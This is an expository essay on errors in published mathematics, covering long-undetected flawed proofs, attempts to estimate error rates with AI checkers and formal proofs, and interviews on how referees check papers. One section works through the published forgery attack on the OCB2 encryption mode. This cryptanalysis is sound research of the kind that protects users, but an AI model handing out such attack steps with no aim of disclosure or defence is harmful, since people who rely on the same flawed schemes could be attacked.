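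Trying a few maps would probably not have exposed the error. In *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) turned the method into an algorithm, which five groups programmed separately. They ran it on the map above, known as the Fritsch graph, for all 362,880 ways of numbering the countries, which determines the order in which the algorithm colours them. Four programs failed on about 14% of the numberings and the fifth on 3.6%, although all five should have agreed. On another nine-country map, every program failed less than 2% of the time. Gethner and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the method never fails on maps with eight countries or fewer.

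Kempe could not repair his argument for the four color theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer check of 1,834 configurations.

### Baker's missing case

In a three-page proof published in 1970, the analyst I. N. Baker claimed that no transcendental entire function has two separate completely invariant regions. A transcendental entire function is a smooth function of a complex number, defined on the whole plane, that is not a polynomial, such as e^z. Baker was studying what happens when such a function is applied repeatedly. A region is completely invariant if the points that land in it are exactly the points already in it.

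The argument uses only the shapes of the regions:

1. Suppose that G₁ and G₂ are separate regions without holes, and that the points landing in each of them form one connected piece.
2. Choose a point z₁ in G₁ on which two different points, p₁ and q₁, land. Draw a segment from z₁ to a point z₂ in G₂. Two separate arcs land on this segment, one running from p₁ to a point p₂ and the other from q₁ to a point q₂.
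3. Join p₁ to q₁ through points that land in G₁, and p₂ to q₂ through points that land in G₂. After some trimming, the four arcs enclose a four-sided patch D.
4. The function sends the edge of D into the segment and two loops, one in G₁ and one in G₂. The image of D must then extend to infinity, which is impossible because D is bounded.

The error is in line 4, because the area beside the segment does not always extend to infinity. It does in the natural picture, a dumbbell with two small loops joined by the segment. Since G₂ has no holes, a loop inside it cannot enclose z₁, but G₂ can start at z₂, curl most of the way around z₁ and cross the segment a second time. The piece of segment between the crossings then closes the gap, enclosing a bounded area that can contain the image of D.

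Julien Duval noticed this in 2016, 46 years after the proof was published. In *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018) then proved that no repair along the same lines is possible. For the function e^z + z, they constructed infinitely many disjoint regions without holes, where the points that the function maps into each region form a connected set. These regions are not completely invariant, so Baker's theorem might still be true, but a proof would have to use the repeated application of the function as well as the shapes of the regions. They proved the theorem under various extra conditions and described the general case as open.

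Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith also found the same flaw in five later papers, published between 1975 and 2008, including one by Baker. One published theorem is false. Five other results relied on the flawed theorems but could still be proved, in some cases with a slightly weaker lemma. Three papers had extended Baker's result to functions on a plane with one point removed, and their proofs are no longer valid. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith warn that their list may be incomplete, because some of the affected papers are heavily cited for other results.

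Domínguez and Sienra attempted a new proof in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components* (2018). Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith rejected the first version because it still made no essential use of applying the function repeatedly, so it would also rule out the regions they had constructed for e^z + z. This objection shows that the proof contains an error, but not where the error is.

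### Roos's theorem on limits

Baker's proof failed for unusually shaped regions. Jan-Erik Roos's 1961 theorem failed for unusual algebraic systems, although the same statement about ordinary groups has a two-line proof.

Let A₀, A₁, A₂, … be abelian groups. (An abelian group is a set with a well-behaved addition and subtraction, such as the integers.) Suppose each group after the first has a map to the one before it, and we are given an element aₙ in each Aₙ. The problem is to find elements xₙ in Aₙ such that xₙ minus the image of xₙ₊₁ equals aₙ for every n. This is easy if every element of each group is the image of some element in the next. We can choose any x₀, then an x₁ whose image is x₀ − a₀, then an x₂ whose image is x₁ − a₁, and so on.

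If the maps miss some elements, there may be no solution. Let every group be the integers, let every map be doubling, and let the specified elements be 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Then x₀ = 1 + 4x₂ = 1 + 4 + 16x₄, and continuing in this way shows that 3x₀ + 1 is divisible by every power of 4. Only 0 has that property, but 3x₀ + 1 is never 0 for an integer x₀.

An object called lim¹ measures this kind of failure and is zero when the problem always has a solution. Roos claimed that in any "AB4*" abelian category, lim¹ is zero for a class of sequences that includes all those whose maps are surjective. AB4* means that infinite products exist and are well behaved. The objects of an abelian category behave like abelian groups but need not have elements, so we can't simply choose x₀, then x₁, then x₂.

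*A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* (2002) disproved a theorem of Roos that, according to Neeman, many people knew and used. Neeman's counterexample uses strange abelian categories that come up naturally in the study of triangulated categories. Neeman kept the account short and non-technical so that people who had relied on the theorem could read it, and Pierre Deligne added an appendix with another way to see the counterexample. Roos and Ofer Gabber later proved the theorem under two further conditions, which ordinary categories of modules satisfy, so someone working only with modules could have used the false theorem without reaching a false result.

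### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two errors in his own published work in a lecture, *Univalent Foundations* (2014). The first was in a paper written in 1992–93 that supported much of motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their research. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Deligne took notes and checked every step, and only then did Voevodsky discover that a key lemma was false. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

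Voevodsky thought this happened because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and "looks similar to arguments known to be correct".

The second error lasted longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids capture all shapes up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that their main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky still believed they were right until autumn 2013.

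He gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the 1989 proof went wrong, so the mistake might equally have been in the counterexample. Second, both authors had strong reputations by then. Other researchers stopped using the result, but none publicly challenged them. Deciding between the two papers required finding a wrong step in one of them, and the people best placed to look were already satisfied with their own proof.

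Voevodsky also described an error in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch that had helped to found motivic cohomology. Andrei Suslin found the mistake in the proof of the paper's first lemma. A new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

These experiences led Voevodsky to start checking his own work formally, with a proof assistant.

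### A security proof with a working attack

A wrong proof in cryptography can do harm outside mathematics, because companies may build software on a system that somebody has proved secure. In 2004, Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, a method that encrypts a message and attaches a tag so that the recipient can detect tampering. OCB2 became part of an international (ISO) standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who knew almost all of a single message and saw its encryption could forge other messages.

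The attack takes a few lines. Write E for the underlying cipher with its secret key, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Combining with the same string twice cancels out, so s ⊕ s ⊕ t = t. For each message, OCB2 derives secret strings called masks, a for the first block and b for the second. With full-length blocks and tags and no extra data, it works like this:

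- If the first block M is not the last, its encryption is a ⊕ E(a ⊕ M).
- If M is the last block, its encryption is M ⊕ E(a ⊕ ℓ) in first position and M ⊕ E(b ⊕ ℓ) in second position, where ℓ is a public code for the block's length.
- The tag of a one-block message M is E(a ⊕ b ⊕ M).

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block, M₂, the attacker knows. The encrypted blocks are C₁ = a ⊕ E(a ⊕ ℓ) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(b ⊕ ℓ). The attacker then sends the recipient the single encrypted block C₁ ⊕ ℓ with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂, reusing the message number so that the masks stay the same.

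The recipient decrypts the block by combining it with E(a ⊕ ℓ), which gives a ⊕ ℓ. The correct tag for that message is E(a ⊕ b ⊕ a ⊕ ℓ), which simplifies to E(b ⊕ ℓ). This equals M₂ ⊕ C₂, the tag the attacker sent, so the recipient accepts a message the sender never wrote.

The security proof relies on a theorem about a building block with two modes, an ordinary mode that applies the mask again after the cipher and a last-block mode that does not. The theorem assumes that nobody uses the same mask and input in both modes. A sender who follows the rules meets this condition, because every message has fresh masks. But a recipient who decrypts a shortened forgery uses the mask a in the last-block mode after the sender has used it in the ordinary mode. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) attributes the fault to OCB2 not always meeting the theorem's conditions.

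Inoue and Minematsu had reexamined the OCB2 security proof for educational purposes and to look for possible improvements. They found what seemed to be a small flaw and first tried to fix it, because they strongly believed the design was secure. Within three weeks of their first report, other researchers had extended the attack to recover entire messages. ISO began to remove OCB2 from the standard. The slides *Attacks Only Get Better* list the JavaScript library SJCL and the note-taking program Joplin as software that used OCB2.

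The attacks do not work against OCB1 or the later OCB3. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a small flaw in the OCB3 proof as well, which again involves an unstated condition. (A nonce is the message number.)

### A retraction from Inventiones

Authors sometimes withdraw a theorem without knowing whether it is true. In 2009 Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a theorem they had published in 2005 in *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. They wrote that it "should be considered an open problem" (quoted in Bernstein's *Proof errors*, an online list of such cases). The theorem was about the Johnson kernel, a group of symmetries of a surface like a doughnut with several holes. Biss and Farb had claimed that no finite set of these symmetries generates the whole group. About a decade later, Mikhail Ershov and Sue He proved that a finite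 set does generate it for surfaces with at least twelve holes.

Bernstein also lists a retraction from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a journal of similar standing. In 2007 Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem published there in 1999 and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

### How the errors survived

| Proof | Years undetected | What was wrong | How it came to light | What happened to the theorem |
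|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 | Two legal colour swaps can conflict | Heawood's map | True; proved in 1976 |
| Roos, 1961 | 41 | A fact about groups does not hold in every category of the stated type | Neeman's counterexample | False as stated; true with extra conditions |
| Baker, 1970 | 46 | One arrangement of the regions is missing | Duval's observation | Reopened; true with extra conditions |
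| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1989 | 9 until the counterexample, 24 until Voevodsky accepted it | Not located when Simpson refuted the result | Simpson's counterexample | False |
| Voevodsky, 1993 | About 7 | A key lemma is false | Line-by-line check during lectures | Applications saved by a weaker lemma |
| Rogaway (OCB2), 2004 | 14 | A condition of a supporting theorem fails | Rereading the proof | False; working attacks |
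| Biss and Farb, 2005 | 4 | Authors withdrew the proof | Retraction | False for surfaces with at least twelve holes |

Several of these steps closely resemble correct ones. A single colour swap is safe, and so is the OCB2 building block when the sender uses it. A reader who knows the safe version recognises the pattern and moves on, because checking all its conditions takes longer. Citing a theorem only by name carries the same risk.

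Readers also hesitate to accuse a famous author of a mistake. *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* (Brent, 2021) describes how Henri Poincaré won a prize from the king of Sweden and Norway in the late 1880s for an essay on the motion of three bodies under gravity. While preparing the essay for print, the sub-editor Edvard Phragmén found a passage he could not follow. He asked about it, but wrote that if the author had been anyone else, he would not have hesitated to call it a great mistake. A year later, after the journal had printed the essay and begun to send out copies, Poincaré admitted that the main claim was invalid. The correction was about twice as long as the original and led him to discover chaos.

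An error in a proof is also harder to detect when the conclusion is true. No map needs five colours, so testing Kempe's theorem on maps would only have increased people's confidence in it. The error shows up only if someone tests the method. Similarly, the applications of Voevodsky's false lemma all turned out to be correct. A false theorem gives readers more chances to notice a contradiction, but only if they work with cases where it fails, and users of Roos's theorem had little reason to look at Neeman's strange categories.

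Later papers can make a result look better tested than it is. Authors who cite a theorem usually rely on its statement without rereading the proof. Even authors who follow the proof may copy the mistake, as the five later papers with Baker's flaw show. Brent found a more recent example in a 2021 preprint by Léo Agélas, which claimed to prove a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. Its central lemma extended a 2016 theorem by Vassilev-Missana, and Agélas borrowed the argument from that theorem's proof. The theorem gave a formula relating an infinite sum over the primes to one over all whole numbers.

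Brent computed both sides at one value and got 1.2159 and 1.2230, so the formula is false. It fails because it has no term for numbers with three different prime factors. The smallest such number is 30, so anyone comparing the two sides term by term would have found agreement up to 29.

Several seminars read Voevodsky's paper without finding the false lemma. If they all accepted the lemma because it looked familiar, the later readings added little to the first. Deligne's check was different because he went through every step.

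### Why these cases give no error rate

People write up cases like these because the author was famous, the error lasted a long time, or its consequences spread. The reports omit errors that nobody has found, most errors caught before publication, and the sound papers needed for comparison. Brent does include one famous error caught before publication, the gap that Nick Katz found while refereeing Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

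The same selection affects the ages in the table. An error from 2005 cannot yet have lasted 41 years, so recent errors look short-lived even if many others from the same year are still undiscovered. Selection also affects the methods of discovery, because a counterexample to a well-known theorem is publishable, while a reader who finds a gap and fills it privately may leave no record.

Bernstein complains that Wikipedia's list of such errors consists mostly of old examples, which can suggest that the problem has gone away. His own list, which he also calls incomplete, continues to October 2026, when Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups. The newer cases show that errors still occur, but they don't give an error rate. Estimating one requires choosing the papers before looking for errors in them.

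## Audits: how often published mathematics contains errors

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of journal papers and had experts read every one closely. Existing audits rely on one unusually careful reviewer, AI readers, formal proofs, or test questions with known answers. The share of papers they report as having errors ranges from under 4% to over 99%, largely because they count different things.

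### One careful reader

The best-known figure comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who counted the errors found by one reader, the Berkeley algebraist George Bergman. Bergman wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short accounts of published papers. Few of its reviewers read the papers carefully, but Bergman did. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) judged that 28 of the 84 reviews, a third, reported an error. Eleven of these reported an incorrect result. In the other 17 papers, the proof was wrong, but the result may still be true.

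Lamport defined an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, and left out mistakes that were easy to fix. The definition excludes typos, but applying it requires guessing what the author believed. By 1993, Lamport had classified the first 51 reviews and counted 17 errors. Lamport classified them again about 25 years later and got the same count. One review was borderline, and Lamport chose the classification that reproduced the earlier total, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

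*Errors in Proofs* (2019) reports that 11 of 84 papers, or 13%, contained an incorrect result. People often quote the figure as "a third of published theorems are wrong". Lamport used to say something similar in talks but withdrew it in that paper.

Even if these were a random sample of papers in ring theory, Bergman's field, 84 papers would be too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 44% for papers with any error, and 7% to 22% for papers with an incorrect result. The errors are also not independent, since two theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in the set. Bergman presumably missed some errors, which would make the true share higher. On the other hand, Lamport mentions no second reader who checked Bergman's objections. Lamport sees no reason why other fields should be very different, but has no data from them.

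In October 2026, according to Bernstein, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in a 2023 paper and alluded to errors in four others out of "a few dozen". This even looser count suggests a rate of roughly one in ten, with no definition of an error.

### Published corrections

Published corrections are relatively easy to count because databases index them, so they offer one way to estimate an error rate. Joseph Grcar's *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature* (2013), the only earlier paper with relevant data that Lamport found, measures the share of papers with a published erratum or corrigendum. Grcar stated that few errors come to light that way.

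A correction appears only if a reader finds the error, the reader tells somebody, the author accepts that it is an error, and the journal prints the correction. Suppose, for illustration, that each step happens half the time. Then only one error in 16 leads to a correction, and a field in which a third of papers contain errors would show corrections to about 2% of its papers.

There is some evidence that the last two stages often fail. In "Reliable Research Literature", a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain (2007) complained that some good journals do nothing about serious errors and that some even obstruct significant corrections. Stoimenow (2022) describes specific cases of poor editorial handling and blames complacency and automation. Bernstein cites Theodore Hill's counterexamples to a 2006 paper to illustrate how broken the correction process is. All three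 are complaints by people with particular cases in mind, so they help explain why the count is too low but not by how much.

### AI readers

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman did. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran one on tens of thousands of papers from the preprint archive arXiv, many of which may not have been refereed. The system compares a paper's argument with a language model's own proof and gives a verdict such as "paper incomplete", "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

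| Field | Papers | Papers with errors, according to the system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin does not report having mathematicians check a sample of these verdicts. The percentages therefore show how often the system objected to a paper, but it is unknown how often those objections were correct.

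The examples are not reassuring. The system found fault with seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but for four of them the verdict was "both wrong", meaning that the model had also failed to produce a correct proof of its own. One of the four concerns when an infinite sum of powers of x has a simple formula. The system's proposed counterexample to Euler uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, with the claim that the gaps between them are unbounded and the sum is nevertheless (1 + x)/(1 − x³). The formula is correct, but the gaps are always 1 or 2.

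The treatment of incomplete proofs also seems to vary. Another of the seven Euler papers is on the list with the verdict "paper incomplete". But in category theory 29% of the verdicts were "paper incomplete", so the 6.1% rate cannot include most of them.

Rivin's totals conflict as well. The abstract mentions over 37,000 papers and the conclusion over 65,000, while the rows above add up to 48,996. Category theory has an error rate of 0% in some passages and 6.1% in others. The error rate for geometric topology is based on 446 papers, but a table of journal recommendations for the same field covers 13,198. The differences between fields may also be due more to the model than to the mathematicians, as Rivin partly concedes by suggesting that category theory is easier for automated analysis.

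*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) sampled 2,500 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers at random from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, and another removed false alarms from the list. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

This definition is much broader than Lamport's and includes wrong cross-references, slips in formulas, and tables that disagree with the text. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the flags. A narrower count includes only papers with a "potentially substantive" mistake, one that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. These made up 24% of the papers at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% in TMLR, or 27% of all 2,500. The overall share is close to Lamport's third, but probably by coincidence,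 because the two figures measure different things in different fields.

Bianchi and colleagues then examined 316 flags from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. One confirmed mistake was an invalid step in probability theory that undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Many false alarms came from the software that converts a PDF into text. In one paper it dropped a square root, turning a correct convergence rate of 1/√n into 1/n, which the checker flagged.

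The 83.2% may not hold for the whole sample. Bianchi and colleagues did the judging themselves, and they drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. Severity was also harder to judge than correctness. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as substantive and the human judges 86, but only 62 were labelled substantive by both.

### From flags to an error rate

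Two numbers are enough to turn a count of flags into an estimate of the number of errors. Precision is the share of flags that are real, so multiplying the flags by precision gives the real errors that the checker found. Recall is the share of all real errors that the checker finds, so dividing by recall gives the total:

real errors = flags × precision ÷ recall

Bianchi and colleagues measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, which gives an estimate of 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

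But planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, which the author and referees have already missed. The estimate rises to 12.9 mistakes per paper if the checker finds only 30% of natural mistakes, and falls to 4.3 if it finds 90%.

The same formula works for whole papers instead of individual mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged papers that contain an error, and recall is the share of flawed papers that the system flags. Rivin gives neither, so the table shows what the 11.4% for dynamical systems would mean under different assumptions.

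| | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 30% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Precision 60% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| Precision 90% | 34.2% | 17.1% | 11.4% |

The true rate could be a third of the flagged rate or three times as high. Having experts judge a few hundred flags would show which row applies, but not which column, because recall depends on errors that nobody has flagged. Measuring recall directly would require someone to read the unflagged papers as carefully as Bergman would have.

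An easier way to estimate how many errors a set of papers contains is to compare what two checkers find. Suppose one finds 30 real errors, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker found 10 of the first one's 30 errors, or a third. If it also finds a third of all errors, there are 60, and the two checkers together have missed 20. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. Two language models with similar training may miss the same ones, as human readers do, and the estimate will then be too low.

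### Formal proofs as an audit

Translating a proof into a formal language requires justifying every step, so formalisation also works as a slow audit. It produces few lasting false alarms, because a translator who gets stuck has to find out why. Eberl and Paulson, who work with the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed such errors on a mailing list. Eberl suggested that formalising almost any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. Paulson thought a recent example might be the first to lead to a published correction in the journal that printed the original proof.

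Serious errors were harder to find. In 2014, participants in a discussion on the foundations of mathematics knew of no convincing case in which formalisation had exposed a significant error. By 2020, there were at least two such cases (Chow, *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*).

A well-known later case comes from the project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024 the project needed a result from a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby, and the proof of the paper's Lemma 8 turned out to be faulty. Bernstein's list quotes Kevin Buzzard's view that the lemma "seems to be false", and mentions errors in a 1978 book appendix on the same topic. According to a *New Scientist* report that Wheeler quotes, Antoine Chambert-Loir found the problem while translating, and mathematicians quickly repaired it. The error never put the final theorem in doubt. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports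 that Anthropic's model Claude completed the whole formalisation in eleven days in 2026.

Joseph Tooby-Smith, a researcher at the University of Bath, found a more damaging error in physics. A much-cited 2006 paper on a theory with two pairs of Higgs bosons gave a condition meant to guarantee a stable solution. While formalising the theorem in Lean, Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition but is not stable. The 2006 authors agreed and planned a correction, as the Ukrainian outlet Focus reported in *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки*. Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to cause problems in later papers.

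This was the first physics paper that Tooby-Smith had checked in this way, and he was not looking for an error. Still, one paper is very little evidence of how often papers contain errors, especially since a clean result would have attracted much less attention.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, provide something closer to an audit. They used AI agents to formalise parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills hundreds of papers and books. Their system started from three sources, found twelve more that it needed, and consulted over 1,000 pages. They list four faults:

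- A definition that appears in two books has the letter M where it should have H.
- A lemma omits the condition that a certain number is odd. The condition does hold where the book uses the lemma.
- A theorem in Huppert's textbook has a factor in the wrong place.
- A proof by Higman lists one basis element too many.

They also found two pairs of sources that define the same thing differently, which is inconvenient but not an error.

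Huppert's theorem listing all the subgroups of certain finite groups is false as printed, but moving one factor, d, corrects it. The error is in the line on subgroups of order p^m × t, where p is a prime and the full group comes from the prime power p^f. The printed line requires t to divide both (p^m − 1)/d and p^f − 1, but the correct conditions are that t divides p^m − 1 and (p^f − 1)/d. For odd primes, d is 2. When p = 3, m = 1 and f = 2, the printed conditions require t to divide 1 and 8, so t can only be 1. The correct ones require t to divide 2 and 4, so t can also be 2. The printed list therefore omits a subgroup with six elements.

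Nie and colleagues repaired all four faults, none of which threatened a main theorem. There may have been more than four, because the system fixed many problems automatically and recorded them only in its logs, which the team searched afterwards.

Axiom Math, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion, has reported much larger numbers from the same area. According to Bernstein's list, in October 2026 it gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification. A counterexample shows that a claim is false as stated, not just that its proof has a gap. But a small slip, such as Huppert's misplaced factor, can also produce counterexamples. It is unclear how serious the errors are without knowing how many of the claims need only an extra condition or a corrected symbol. There is also no count of the claims that Axiom checked and found correct. The company wants to sell verified foundations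 for software, so it benefits if people believe that unverified mathematics is unreliable.

Axiom has also formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, turning about 7,654 pages into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. This could have given a good error rate, because the text was fixed in advance and covers a whole subject, but Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives no count of the errors that Axiom's agents found. Another project concerned Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly end up with different ones. Lean reportedly flagged a problem during this work, but the theorem itself is not in doubt.

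| Source of the faults | False as printed | Other faults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roby's 1976 paper | One lemma, apparently | Not counted | Repaired |
| 2006 physics paper | The main theorem | None reported | Authors agreed to a correction |
| Sources used by Nie and colleagues | One lemma, one theorem | One definition, one proof step | All repaired |
| Axiom: finite simple groups | More than 30 claims | Not counted | Unclear |
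| Axiom: Aumann's theorem | None | Possibly a gap | Theorem stands |
| Axiom: Stacks Project | Not reported | Not reported | Formalised |

Outside Axiom's work, then, four printed statements were false, and only the one in physics was a paper's main result.

A formalisation can also succeed without confirming the printed proof. If an AI system cannot follow one of the author's steps, it may prove the result another way, and the faulty step goes unreported unless somebody searches the logs. The system may also translate the theorem wrongly. Nie and colleagues' system once put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake was found only when the theorem turned out to be unusable in a later argument. Reviewers sent back 11 of the 14 sections in one part of the project at least once. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes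 a similar problem in a project by Meta, where Lean experts quickly found mistakes in an AI translation of a textbook. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of the translation against the original.

Formalisation can find errors that ordinary reading misses, even when the same kind of model does both. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that several independent AI reviews had passed. When the author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to translate it into Lean, the attempt exposed gaps in two cases of the argument within about a day, and the model repaired them. More than a week later, a comparison with the paper showed that part of the Lean proof still relied on assumptions not in the paper.

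### Test questions written by experts

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, tests AI systems on hard mathematical problems whose answers other people and models can try to reproduce. Expert mathematicians wrote the original 350 problems, and other experts reviewed each one. According to Epoch AI, further reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors in about one problem in 20.

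An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath in 2026 found far more errors. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), Epoch AI announced in May that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists, for June, 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. There were errors in 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, of which Epoch AI removed five, and in 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier, of which it removed seven.

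If the human reviewers were looking for the same kinds of error, they caught only about one in eight. That comparison may be unfair, since they saw only a subsample and may have used a different threshold. But it shows how much an error rate based on one round of reading can miss. The 42% may also be too low, because nobody knows what share of errors the AI-assisted review caught.

These problems are not published theorems, so their error rate does not carry over to journals. Most of them are private, so few people could have noticed a mistake. Making a problem public does not help much, though. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first FrontierMath problem to appear in public contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently no one had told its author until one reader did. When developers use an incorrect answer key for testing or training, it marks correct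 solutions as wrong.

Stump and colleagues audited their own collection of 100 research-level questions. All the contributors could see one another's questions and solutions, which led to some corrections. A language model then flagged 16 possible problems, and the team revised 12 questions and removed three. The team later compared the stored answers with those from stronger models and found four that were still wrong. The corrected answer matched GPT-5.5 Pro's in three cases, and in the fourth the model was also wrong.

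## Interviews and surveys: what referees check

A third of the published papers that Bergman reviewed contained an error. To find out what referees do with a paper before publication, Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' reports. The editors had also been referees and authors.

Most of the editors interviewed worked for the better journals, because editors there were more willing to talk. Several believed that referees check less at lower-ranked journals, and one said that refereeing there is almost non-existent. If they are right, the interviews make refereeing look more thorough than it is across mathematics. But one editor pointed out that lower-ranked journals ask less sought-after referees, who have more time, so some papers at those journals are checked more carefully.

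### From submission to decision

In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2024), a companion paper based on the same interviews, Greiffenhagen describes how leading journals began in the early 2000s to ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether a paper's results would be important enough to publish if they were correct. These first outside readers do not check the proofs. One editor expects an answer to take one to five minutes, and another thinks an expert needs half an hour. Submissions had grown so fast that editors could no longer get a full report on each paper, and most rejections were for lack of interest anyway.

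A paper that gets past this stage goes to a technical referee, who is often younger and has more time. According to one editor, older referees tend to skip the proof of a lemma if they can see how to prove it themselves. Editors at some journals estimate the chance of acceptance at this point as 80–90%, since only an error is likely to lead to rejection. Editors at other journals estimate that it is still below half, because the technical referee also judges importance. These figures are impressions, as Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics.

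Interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six in other disciplines. But one referee said that 50 hours was not unusual, and another recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. Ten hours on a 30-page paper is 20 minutes a page, which is how long the professor in Buzzard's story needed to fill a single gap.

An author may spend months or years on a proof, and refereeing it usually takes far less work. But one interviewee thought that refereeing a paper well is almost as hard as writing one. Referees avoid much of that work by leaving steps unchecked.

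Because checking is so slow, editors usually ask for only one report, and one editor called a second report a waste of time. They make exceptions for especially notable results and for papers that combine methods from different fields. Editors also regard correctness as objective, so some let the author suggest a technical referee, though they would not do so for a referee who judges importance. A referee who learned the argument from its author may have accepted the same mistake. Nick Katz listened to Andrew Wiles lecture on his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and did not notice the flaw that he later found as a referee.

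Some referees certify that everything is correct, some write that they found no mistakes, and some admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. Others comment only on the first half of the paper. By the time such a report arrives, the editor may have held the paper for many months and be reluctant to start again. One editor admitted to "grudgingly" publishing most such papers as they stood.

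Editors can also overrule the person who checked the mathematics. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes how the journal *Econometrica* handled Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's paper on their theorem about economic equilibrium. An associate editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps objected strongly to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on another referee's report, which had only a few lines and four typographical corrections, and on detailed comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem.

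### How referees read

Many interviewees said they do not read a paper line by line. They first look for the overall structure of the argument, then read its key steps closely. If the problem is well known, an expert has often tried to solve it and knows where the difficulty lies. One interviewee opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because the decisive step has to be there. Referees skip steps they think they could prove themselves. One had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and accepted the second part on trust.

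Referees slow down when something looks wrong. A theorem may seem too strong, a small lemma may not fit with other papers, or the methods may seem too weak for the conclusion. Careless writing in one passage of an otherwise detailed paper is another warning sign. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing and heard much the same. The mathematicians compared a paper's results with what they already knew and usually checked in detail only what surprised them.

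Reading like this is a good way to catch a false theorem that conflicts with known results, or an ambitious claim with no new idea behind it. Skipping a lemma also does little harm if the referee really could prove it, because the lemma is then true and an error in the author's proof of it doesn't undermine the main theorem.

But a referee who sees how a proof would go can still miss errors that carrying it out would reveal. If a standard technique fails in one unusual case, the referee may expect it to work for the same reason the author did. Kempe's double colour swap was an error of this kind, and because the theorem was true, nothing about the result looked suspicious. An error may also be far from the proof's turning point, like the one in Bloch's 1986 paper, which was in the proof of the first lemma.

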